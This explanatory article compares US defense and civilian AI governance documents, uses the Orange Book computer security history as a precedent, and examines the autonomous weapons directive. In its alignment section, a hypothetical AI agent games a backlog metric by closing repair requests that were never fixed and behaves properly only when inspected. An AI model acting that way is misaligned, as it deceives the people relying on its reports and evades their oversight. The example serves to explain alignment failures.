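# When Defense Agencies Set AI Norms Before Civilian Government Does

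## The institutions, the documents and the order in which they came

The US Department of Defense has had written rules on autonomous weapons since 2012, and in February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for all of its artificial intelligence (AI). The president gave civilian agencies their own principles ten months later, and they received binding instructions only in 2024. Documents like these set norms, shared expectations about how people should build, test, buy or use AI, whether or not the law backs them. Because the military wrote several of them early, it matters whether later civilian and commercial norms came from the defense ones or just came later, and whether a military start helped or hindered efforts to make AI safe. The department, also known as the Pentagon, has used Department of War as a second name since September 2025.

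### The defense bodies and the civilian ones

The Defense Innovation Board advises the Pentagon but has no power to give orders. The Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019) describes it as an independent federal advisory committee whose members, drawn from industry, universities and think tanks, study questions and present their findings to the department's leaders. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which existed from 2018 to 2022, was a working office inside the department. When the secretary of defense adopted the five principles in 2020, the department's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* named the JAIC as the focal point for implementing them.

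Its successor is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced the handover in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), a report on the department's AI program. According to GAO, the CDAO has primary responsibility for AI policy and writes the guidance, while the military services and defense agencies carry it out with their own staff and money. In August 2025 the office moved down the hierarchy, from reporting to the deputy secretary to reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering.

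No single civilian office corresponds to the CDAO. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and technical standards, and its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is a voluntary guide. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, tells agencies how to run themselves. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the government and writes the terms on which companies sell through it. A secretary of defense can adopt principles, assign an office to carry them out and order new contract language, all by memo. Separate civilian bodies handle those steps, which probably explains some of the Pentagon's head start.

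### The Google protest

The five principles grew partly out of a labor dispute. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which uses AI to detect and identify objects in imagery and video, and Google worked on it under contract. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition calling on the company to stop. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published AI principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons (dropped in February 2025). In July 2018 the Pentagon's leadership, under Secretary Jim Mattis, asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for military AI.

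Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, wrote that the department knew it depended on Silicon Valley for talent, feared more refusals like Google's, and commissioned the study to show that it took ethics seriously. Klare saw a second motive in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition pressing for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons. The dates fit this reading, but Klare inferred the motive and quoted no official who stated it. The department's own 2019 account did not mention Google and presented the work as part of an AI strategy under which the military would lead on ethical guidelines.

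The board, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, spent 15 months on the principles. Its members interviewed more than 100 people, held public listening sessions and ran two practical exercises with military, intelligence and academic experts. They approved the principles unanimously at Georgetown University on October 31, 2019. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted a reworded version in a memo of February 21, 2020, which the department announced three days later. If Klare is right, civilian engineers had already influenced the Pentagon's norm by the time it could affect anyone else's.

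### Principle, directive and contract clause

Esper's memo is the weakest of the three instruments the Pentagon and GSA have used to set AI norms. A memo of principles states aims for the signing official's subordinates. Outsiders cannot enforce it, and the official or a successor can replace it with another memo.

A directive is a standing order that assigns duties to particular offices. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers every part of the department, including the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. It governs how they develop and use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and requires senior officials to approve certain systems in advance. It creates no duties for anyone outside the department, such as the Commerce Department or a software company selling to hospitals.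 It is also fairly easy to replace. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the version of January 25, 2023, which cancelled the one of November 21, 2012.

Officials can also write a principle into a directive. The 2023 directive reprints all five ethical principles, which began as a memo, and requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them.

Only Congress can remove a requirement it has written into law, but neither the principles nor the directive is a statute. In January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". On its face, that authority covers both documents.

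A contract clause works differently because it binds a company. GSA's AI clause, 552.239-7001 in its acquisition regulation, covers purchases of large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) and of products built on them. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (October 2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting terms of service. A contractor that materially violates the clause must notify the government within 72 hours. The contractor must also pass requirements down to subcontractors, though *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that this applies only to those that handle government data.

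Who can undo such a clause depends on whether a company has signed it. GSA issued the text as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulation that can take effect before formal rulemaking. GSA's senior procurement executive, Jeffrey Koses (2026), explained the process in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*. A deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or incorporates it into the regulation, and rulemaking includes a public comment period. GSA can therefore withdraw the clause from future contracts on its own. But a contracting officer may add the new terms to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration", which in contract law means giving the company something of value in return.

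Executive orders and OMB memos are the nearest civilian equivalents of a directive. They bind agencies, and a president or a budget director can revoke them. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, notes that binding private contractors typically also means writing the requirements into the Federal Acquisition Regulation or an agency's own purchasing rules.

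Officials do not always repeal policies that are easy to repeal. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI when he returned to office, and in April 2025 OMB rescinded and replaced the memo on agency use of AI that followed from it. Yet the Brookings analysts found more continuity than change. The new memo still required agencies to test high-impact systems before deployment, to assess and monitor them, and to allow for human intervention. It also kept the post of chief AI officer, which at least 57 agencies had filled by July 2024.

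### Alignment, lawful use and reliability

An AI system is aligned if its goals and behavior match what its developers and users intend, including when no one is checking. Most of the documents described so far deal with related matters, such as lawful use and reliability. Rules on lawful use apply to people and set out what a commander or an agency may do with a system. Reliability concerns performance, meaning whether a system consistently does its specified job in the conditions it was designed for. The Pentagon's principle of reliability uses the term in this sense and calls for testing within "explicit, well-defined uses".

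Lawfulness, reliability and alignment are separate properties, as an invented case shows. A supply office gives an AI agent the task of shortening a backlog of repair requests, and the agent closes requests without anyone having made the repairs. The office has broken no law. The agent runs every day without a fault and the backlog shrinks, so a test that measured only the backlog would rate it as reliable. But the agent is doing something nobody wanted, which is a failure of alignment, and this would be even harder to catch if it closed requests properly whenever an inspector was looking. An image classifier that mistakes trucks for tanks in fog is unreliable, but it isn't pursuing any aim of its own. A system that faithfully carries out a criminal order is aligned with the person who gave the order, though the use is unlawful.

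The definition is unclear when developers and users want different things. A developer might train a model to decline certain military tasks and write the same limits into its usage policy, the terms on what customers may do with the model. A military customer might want to use that model for anything the law allows. Whether a model that declines is well aligned then depends on whose intentions count. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" but does not define alignment, so a reader cannot tell whether the statement concerns models that pursue unwanted goals, models that follow their developers' limits, or both.

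### The timeline

The table sets the defense documents beside the civilian ones, with the main company, research and international statements in the last column.

| Date | Defense and intelligence | Civilian federal government | Companies, researchers, international bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | | |
| January 2017 | | | Asilomar AI Principles |
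| June 2018 | | | Google's AI principles |
| July 2018 | Pentagon asks the Defense Innovation Board for ethical principles | | |
| February 2019 | | Executive Order 13859 on American leadership in AI | |
| May 2019 | | | OECD AI Principles |
| October 2019 | Board approves its recommendations | | |
| February 2020 | Five ethical principles | | |
| July 2020 | Principles for the intelligence agencies | | |
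| December 2020 | | Executive Order 13960: nine principles for civilian uses | |
| May 2021 | Deputy secretary's memo on Responsible AI, the program for applying the five principles | | |
| June 2021 | | GAO's AI accountability framework | |
| 2022 | Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway | | |
| January 2023 | Revised Directive 3000.09 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | |
| October 2023 | | Executive Order 14110 (President Biden) | |
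| March 2024 | | OMB memo M-24-10 on using AI | |
| September 2024 | | OMB memo M-24-18 on buying AI | |
| April 2025 | | OMB memos M-25-21 and M-25-22 replace both | |
| January 2026 | AI strategy, with an order to put "any lawful use" terms in contracts | | |
| October 2026 | | GSA's AI contract clause | |

The Pentagon was first by a wide margin to write rules for autonomous weapons, but civilian departments were not developing such weapons and had little reason to write their own.

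Civilian bodies adopted general AI principles before the Pentagon did. In January 2017, AI researchers and others drew up 23 principles at a conference in Asilomar, California, organized by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. One principle called for highly autonomous systems to be designed so that people could be sure their goals and behavior would align with human values. A civilian text therefore mentioned alignment by name three years before the Pentagon adopted its principles. Google published its own list in 2018. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles for trustworthy AI with the support of the United States, nine months before Esper signed the military principles. The Pentagon can still claim to have adopted principles for its own use of AI before the civilian agencies did.

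President Trump's Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2020), cites the Pentagon's principles of February 2020 as guidelines that an agency had "already adopted". The order excludes the Department of Defense and sets out nine principles for uses of AI outside defense and national security. Its reference definition of AI also comes from a defense law, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, although Congress often attaches unrelated measures to that annual bill.

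Civilian follow-through was slow. The order gave OMB 180 days, until June 2021, to post a roadmap for the guidance it planned to write. More than two years after that deadline, GAO was still recommending in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that OMB produce one. OMB disagreed with the recommendation, saying that President Biden's October 2023 order had superseded it. GAO also found that the government had no general guidance on how agencies should acquire and use AI. Even so, 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed reported about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal year 2022, about 200 of them already in operation.

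On March 28, 2024, OMB's director, Shalanda Young (2024), issued the guidance to the heads of executive departments and agencies in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Brookings analysts called it the first binding governmentwide safeguards. The Pentagon's principles therefore preceded the civilian principles by ten months and binding civilian instructions by four years. In the meantime, the department drew up a plan with 64 lines of effort for applying its principles, though the plan's existence does not prove that anyone carried it out.

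For purchasing, the order is partly reversed. OMB issued its first memo on buying AI on September 24, 2024 and replaced it on April 3, 2025, according to the Digital Government Hub's *Organization* listing. The White House (2025) presented the new pair of memos as a way to remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" while protecting privacy and civil rights. The Pentagon did not order its standard "any lawful use" language until January 2026. That language lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, regardless of the developer's usage policy. GSA's clause came nine months after the Pentagon's order.

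Some of the documents published closest together cannot have shaped each other. The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 on January 25, 2023, and NIST published its framework the next day, after many months of separate drafting. It is harder to determine whether the Pentagon's principles shaped Executive Order 13960. The order cites them, but its drafters also had the OECD's text to draw on, and the citation alone does not establish that the nine civilian principles would have read differently without the five military ones.

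## How to tell influence from sequence, with computer security as a precedent

A defense norm influenced a civilian one if the civilian norm would have been different without it. We can't observe what would have happened without the defense norm, so any claim of influence rests on indirect evidence. Four kinds are useful: shared wording that no earlier source explains, records of citation or consultation, people who moved from one body to the other, and laws or purchasing requirements that compelled adoption.

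### What each sign can prove

Shared wording is weak evidence of influence if the words are common ones such as "reliable" or "accountable", which two committees could easily choose independently. An unusual phrase or a mistake that appears in both texts is stronger evidence.

A citation shows that the drafters of the later norm knew about the earlier one, but they may not have relied on it. Officials sometimes decide what a policy will say and then look for a precedent to cite, and they sometimes copy without citing anything. Successive drafts are better evidence because they can show that a passage changed right after a particular office commented on it.

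People who change jobs take their vocabulary and habits with them, so an engineer who helped write a military standard and then joins a software company will probably reuse some of it. But a career history doesn't show what the engineer changed at the company, and people also carry civilian ideas into the military.

Influence is least in doubt when it comes through compulsion. If a purchasing rule requires a company to meet a defense standard, and the company sells everyone the same product, civilian customers also get a product that meets the standard. Even then, the company might have built the same product without the rule.

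Political scientists study this problem under the name policy diffusion. The handbook chapter *Transnational diffusion* defines diffusion as a consequence of interdependence, meaning that governments choose policies partly in response to other governments' choices. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion from convergence, the degree to which policies become more alike. Policies can converge without diffusion when several governments face the same problem and reach the same answer independently.

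Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, examined three types of antismoking policy in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence that cities learned from earlier adopters, competed economically with nearby cities, imitated larger ones and responded to coercion by state governments. Learning means looking at how a policy worked elsewhere, while imitation means copying a prominent city without much regard to results. They found that the effect of imitation was shorter-lived than the effects of the other three mechanisms.

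Each of the same mechanisms should leave a different trace in AI policy. An agency that learned from the Pentagon would keep the parts of a defense norm that had worked and drop the rest. An agency that imitated the Pentagon would copy the norm quickly and closely, including parts that did not suit its own work. Competition would mostly affect companies, as when a vendor seeks a certification because its rival has one. Coercion would appear in statutes and contracts.

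### Common sources and the counterfactual test

Two documents can resemble each other because both drew on a third. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) describes one school of thought that traces policy norms to expert communities and international organizations. If the same experts advise the Pentagon and a civilian agency, the two may publish similar texts without either having read the other's. The OECD's and Google's lists of AI principles are possible common sources.

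The remedy is to set aside everything the earlier source already contained and look at what remains. Suppose a defense text and a later civilian one both call for AI that is "fair, documented and interruptible", but an international declaration had already called for "fair and documented" AI. Then only "interruptible" is evidence of defense influence.

The counterfactual test uses comparisons to estimate what the civilian agency would have written if the defense text had never existed. If a civilian draft that predates the defense text already contains "interruptible", that rules out influence on that point. If a group of foreign governments had the same declaration and no military text to copy but still arrived at the word, that almost rules it out.

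A defense norm can also influence a civilian body that rejects it. Legislators who write a rule to keep the military out of civilian business would have written a different rule without the defense norm. Computer security has examples of both adoption and rejection, and enough time has passed to see how they ended.

### The Orange Book's grades

The military began to worry about computer security when machines started serving many users at once. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) dates the first clear statement of the problem to 1967, when Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects classified government communications, spoke at a computing conference. Peters said that some products on the market stopped one user's program from overwriting another's memory but not from reading it. He argued that protection against reading was just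 as important for classified material.

In August 1983 a Pentagon computer security center within the NSA published criteria for grading commercial systems, which became known as the Orange Book. The Department of Defense (1985) reissued them as *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a mandatory standard for its own components. The criteria gave buyers a way to evaluate systems and language for purchase specifications, and gave manufacturers a guide to what to build. They placed "particular emphasis on preventing the disclosure of data".

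The table lists the grades from lowest to highest. The last column adds up the yearly counts of completed evaluations for 1984 to 1998 in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015). These counts include repeat evaluations of the same product.

| Class | Name | What a system needs | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing; for systems that fail the higher classes | not counted |
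| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users log in and decide who may open their files | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Audit logs that trace actions to individuals; no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Secrecy labels on data, with read and write rules that users cannot waive | 28 |
| B2 | Structured protection | A formal model of the security policy; a search for hidden channels that could leak data | 6 |
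| B3 | Security domains | A security core small enough to analyze and test thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | Verified design | The features of B3, plus formal verification of the design | 4 |

For a C rating, government evaluators had to design and run at least five tests of their own that tried to get around the system's protections. A B rating required at least 15 such tests, and an A rating at least 25.

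### The Bell–LaPadula rules

The rules that begin at class B1 come from a mathematical model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the early 1970s at MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor working for the Air Force. Each user and each file has a security level with two parts: a rank, such as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and a set of subject categories. Write a level as (r, K), where r is the rank and K the set of categories. One level dominates another, (r₁, K₁) ≥ (r₂, K₂), if r₁ is at least as high as r₂ and K₁ contains everything in K₂. The model then imposes two conditions:

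- A user may read a file only if the user's level dominates the file's ("no read up").
- A user may write to a file only if the file's level dominates the user's ("no write down").

Take an analyst who has logged in at Secret with the single category Naval.

| File | May the analyst read it? | May the analyst write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential, Naval | Yes | No |
| Secret, Naval | Yes | Yes |
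| Top Secret, Naval | No | Yes |
| Secret, Nuclear | No | No |

The ban on writing down protects against software that the analyst doesn't control. A program with hidden hostile code, a Trojan horse, could read a Secret file on the analyst's authority and copy it into a Confidential one for someone else to collect. The ban blocks the copy even if the analyst suspects nothing. Bell and LaPadula also proved that if a system starts in a secure state and every permitted operation preserves security, no sequence of those operations can make it insecure.

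"Secure" in that theorem refers only to secrecy. In the third row of the table, the analyst may write to a Top Secret plan without being able to read it. This leaks no secrets, but the analyst could fill the plan with errors. The mandatory rules allow this, so only the ordinary file permissions of the C classes can prevent it.

### Clark and Wilson's objection

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, compared military and commercial security policies in a 1987 paper. They argued that businesses care most about integrity, meaning that nobody, not even an authorized employee, should be able to alter records in ways that lose assets or corrupt the accounts. Companies had guarded against fraud and error long before computers, and Clark and Wilson turned two of those safeguards into rules for software.

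Well-formed transactions let employees change important data only through approved programs that keep the records consistent, much as double-entry bookkeeping requires a matching entry for every payment. Separation of duty divides a task among several people so that none of them can steal without an accomplice. For example, one clerk orders goods, a second confirms they arrived, and a third pays the invoice.

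The Bell–LaPadula rules cannot express either practice because they compare only the level of a user with the level of a file. Clark and Wilson's rules also had to specify which program each user may run on which data. Under the military rules, a payroll clerk at the right level could open the salary file in a text editor and raise her own pay. The Orange Book mentioned fraud as a reason for accountability and required audit logs from class C2 upward. But a log helps investigators after the fraud, and a vendor could not earn a higher grade by preventing it.

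Evidence from civilian agencies supported Clark and Wilson's account of the threat. *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), a report by the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on the bill of that name, summarized testimony from the American Bar Association and the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services. Both had found that insiders with legitimate access committed much of the fraud, and a clearance system does little to stop people who already have clearance. GAO had surveyed 25 civilian systems at 17 agencies and judged all of them vulnerable.

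The Pentagon's evaluators took the criticism seriously. In October 1987 their center and the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency that became NIST the following year, helped sponsor a workshop in response to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Products took longer to change. Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* later called commercial policies "quite alien" to the military thinking that vendors had built into security products. Its example was a consultant who, after reading one company's confidential files, must not open a competitor's. A fixed clearance cannot capture this rule, because what the consultant may read depends on what he or she has read before.

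### The Computer Security Act of 1987

Congress was meanwhile deciding whether the military should set security rules for civilian agencies. In September 1984 the Reagan administration had issued National Security Decision Directive 145, which created a committee with power over the security of classified information and "other sensitive information" throughout the government. Twelve of the committee's 22 voting members represented defense and intelligence agencies, and the NSA's director managed its work. Its chairman, Assistant Secretary of Defense Donald Latham, also signed the foreword to the 1985 Orange Book. The privacy group EPIC later obtained an internal memo by an aide to the NSA's director. As quoted on EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* page, the aide wrote that the NSA had "engineered" the directive, removing the Bureau of Standards from responsibility for the security of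 federal systems.

Latham and the NSA's director, William Odom, told Congress that a separate civilian program would duplicate work they were already doing well. Raymond Kammer, the bureau's deputy director, replied that the two programs would complement each other, though he conceded that the NSA had technical skills his agency was unlikely to acquire. Database companies and civil liberties advocates feared that the NSA would restrict public data, because a 1986 policy under the directive had created a broad category of "sensitive" unclassified information. The White House withdrew that policy in March 1987.

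The *Computer Security Act of 1987* (U.S. Congress, 1988), which became law on January 8, 1988, made the Bureau of Standards responsible for protecting sensitive unclassified information in federal computers. The bureau's authority did not extend to classified systems or to certain military and intelligence systems. It had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only where it found them consistent with the needs of the systems it oversaw. In the news report *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules*, Agres (1988) wrote that the law "wrests control of such decisions from the military".

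The law's stated purpose covers unauthorized modification, fraud and misuse as well as disclosure. This resembles Clark and Wilson's paper, but a subcommittee of the House committee had been hearing testimony on computer fraud since 1984, three years before the paper. Shared experience of dishonest insiders explains the resemblance at least as well as borrowing does, so the law and the paper probably had a common source.

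The military's influence on the law is much easier to establish, because Congress was partly reacting against a military role in civilian security. The House committee cited concern about Directive 145 as one reason for assigning the job to the bureau. Even so, in 1989 the NSA and NIST signed a memorandum that, in EPIC's view, was an attempt to give the NSA power over civilian security again.

### Purchasing and the Common Criteria

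While Congress was moving authority to the civilian side, a purchasing policy spread the military standard to civilian offices. In 1987 Latham's committee issued a rule, which became known as "C2 by '92", requiring agencies that processed national security information to use class C2 systems. Lipner reports that most vendors then had their standard operating systems evaluated for C2, which made it hard for any government customer to buy one that had not been evaluated. Across all classes, no more than six products completed evaluation in any year before 1994, when 17 did.

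The other signs of influence are also present. Roger Schell sponsored the Air Force's early research and became deputy director of the center that published the Orange Book. Steven Lipner worked on the problem at MITRE, reviewed the book while at the computer maker Digital Equipment, and later led the creation of Microsoft's process for developing secure software. Similar wording is weaker evidence here. The Orange Book says its criteria evolved from earlier material by MITRE and the civilian Bureau of Standards, so a later civilian standard might resemble it because of the bureau's own work.

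Commercial operating systems today generally have the access controls that C2 required, though Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. The higher grades failed more clearly. The Orange Book expected vendors to start at C2 and work their way up, but only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, and Digital canceled its high-security system in 1990 for lack of a market. Commercial customers did not want mandatory secrecy rules, and military users struggled with them too. A Navy experiment found that a message system that followed the Bell–LaPadula model was almost unusable. Some of the standard's faults therefore came from committing early to a model that few people had tried in daily work, rather than from applying military priorities to civilians.

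The Orange Book also became outdated. Schaefer, one of its contributors, notes in the retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that its classes were explicitly for standalone computers, and offices were soon connecting theirs. Because the American program accepted only US vendors, other countries set up their own programs, and companies had to pay for two evaluations. Governments negotiated a single international scheme, the Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart in 1999. The new scheme lets buyers choose requirements from a catalog to suit a type of product, whereas the Orange Book offered one fixed series of levels. Out of habit, however, evaluators kept demanding the same extensive design documents for several years. In 2014 the American program concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough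 to justify their cost.

The critique and the statute took about four years to arrive, a replacement standard took 16, and the change in evaluation practice took 31. Trade probably did more than Clark and Wilson's argument to get the standard replaced. Lipner credits the Orange Book with starting government evaluation of commercial products and making vendors pay attention to security, but thinks it also sent researchers into "blind alleys" and did more harm than good. Lipner's years on the vendors' side of the process may have influenced that judgment, but the small number of high-grade products supports at least the claim about wasted effort.

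### How far the precedent fits AI

Military users of computers in the 1970s had an urgent need, depended on commercial products and wrote detailed requirements before civilian agencies did. All of this applies to AI to some degree, as does the danger that a norm will measure the harm its writers fear most and that vendors will design their products to meet that measure. The computer security grades focused on secrecy because it had a precise definition and a theorem, while fraud prevention did not yet have a comparable model. In AI, lawful use and reliability are likewise easier to specify and check than alignment.

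The AI case differs greatly from the computer security precedent, though. The Orange Book set graded tests that a product passed or failed. The Pentagon's five ethical principles contain no such tests, so a civilian agency could adopt them without changing any system, and a vendor could not waste years building products to meet them. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe the military as the most important single customer for computers from the 1940s onward, yet Lipner judges that the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how vendors built products. In AI, the Pentagon depended on Silicon Valley's talent from the start, so its purchasing may have less effect unless civilian agencies adopt the same terms.

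The common-source problem is also more serious for AI, because general civilian principles were already published when the Pentagon adopted its own. The division between military and civilian authority is less secure as well. Congress set that division by statute for computer security, but the separate civilian principles for AI come from Executive Order 13960, which a president can revoke.

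## Human judgment over the use of force

Directive 3000.09 gave the Pentagon its longest head start. A former official of the office that later revised it wrote in War on the Rocks that it was the world's first policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Civilian rules on AI also call for human oversight, so the directive may plausibly have influenced them. But it requires less than many of its critics and some of its readers in the Pentagon have assumed.

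### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which can fire without a person's approval but which a person can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

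Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends on whether the operator decides what to attack, not on its technical sophistication. A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, point them out to the operator, time its own shot and steer itself to the target. An operator who sends a missile against a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, because a specific target group is a discrete set. Sending the missile against any tank of a certain model leaves the selection to the missile.

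Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when nobody can see what is in the seeker's view. The directive treats these missiles as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets will be in view. The same missile could count as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how its users intend to employ it.

The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms, munitions that an operator steers by hand, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed cyber capabilities, so the department saw no need to add them to the directive.

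### The standard, the senior review and the waiver

The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. According to the primer, the standard requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control. A commander could exercise that judgment hours before the weapon finds a target.

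More concrete duties support the standard. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. The military services must certify that their operators are trained to exercise judgment over the use of force.

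Autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, unless an exemption applies. Before formal development, three officials must agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that there is a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials check that requirements such as adequate training, a usable interface and a completed legal review have been met. An approved weapon has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

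The exemptions cover four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again by targeting only materiel;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

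Exempt weapons still go through the department's ordinary acquisition process. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", and the defense law for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

The directive does not ban any weapon. It permits even autonomous weapons designed to kill people, if senior officials approve them and they comply with the law of war. The Congressional Research Service corrects news reports that claimed otherwise, and an article in Lawfare describes the belief in a ban as widespread inside and outside the department. This misreading may have discouraged some projects that the directive allowed.

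### What changed in 2023

The 2023 reissue of the directive was its first major update since 2012, according to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding the five ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to support the review, but no major new limits. The department's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), stated that the core had not changed. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision was not radical and called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical and legal risks.

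The 2023 text also makes smaller changes to the Department of Defense's 2012 text. It drops "human" from "human operator", but both versions define an operator as a person. It is stricter in requiring engagements to stay within an intended area as well as an intended time, but looser in adding the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

The 2023 version omits two safeguards from 2012. One required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform to be incapable of choosing new targets if it lost its radio link. Under the 2023 definitions, a weapon designed to choose new targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode and need senior review, so the practical difference may be small. The other safeguard barred waivers of the legal review. The 2023 waiver paragraph has no such limit, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to review the legality of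 the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons they acquire.

### Meaningful human control and the three loops

Campaigners and some states want a stricter standard, "meaningful human control". The British organization Article 36 began promoting the phrase in 2013. It has no agreed definition, but its supporters generally mean that the people responsible for an attack must understand the weapon and the situation, and have the time and means to intervene. According to The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, 42 states backed the term in a joint statement in September 2025.

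The two standards diverge if a commander sends a weapon to spend six hours searching a stretch of desert for enemy armor. The commander's knowledge of the weapon, the area and the time limit might count as an appropriate level of judgment under the directive. A supporter of meaningful human control would ask whether anyone could still assess or stop an attack in the fifth hour. National policies can blur the distinction. The Cove quotes British defense documents that refer to "appropriate human oversight" in one place and to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement" in another.

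A third vocabulary places the person "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to the directive's categories.

| Common phrase | Directive's category | Operator's role after activation | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | Selects the targets (sometimes before launch) | No |
| Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Can watch and stop an engagement | Yes, except for the listed defensive uses |
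| Human out of the loop | Autonomous without supervision | None required | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel |

The directive does not use any of these phrases or "meaningful human control". In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This is wrong, because the directive defines weapons that need no operator after activation and explains how officials can approve them.

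### A ship's gun in automatic mode

The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at incoming objects without human approval, which makes it an autonomous weapon even though an operator can stop it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition of such weapons, on whose essentials the Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch agree, covers ordinary systems that are decades old.

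Phalanx fits the exemption for defending crewed platforms, so a new gun of this type would not need senior review. The exemption exists because a missile flying at 300 meters per second covers the last three kilometers in ten seconds, which leaves little time to approve each shot. The crew exercises its judgment mainly in deciding when to switch on the automatic mode. Mistakes are still possible. During the Gulf War in 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at decoy material that the battleship USS *Missouri* had released, and some of the rounds hit the *Missouri*.

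### A loitering munition that picks its own target

A loitering munition circles over an area before it dives at a target. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, it is not autonomous if a person has already chosen the target and the munition only waits for a good moment to strike. If the operator instead gives it an area and a type of vehicle to look for, the munition selects the target. No exemption covers this use, because the munition is lethal and not used for defense, so it needs both senior approvals.

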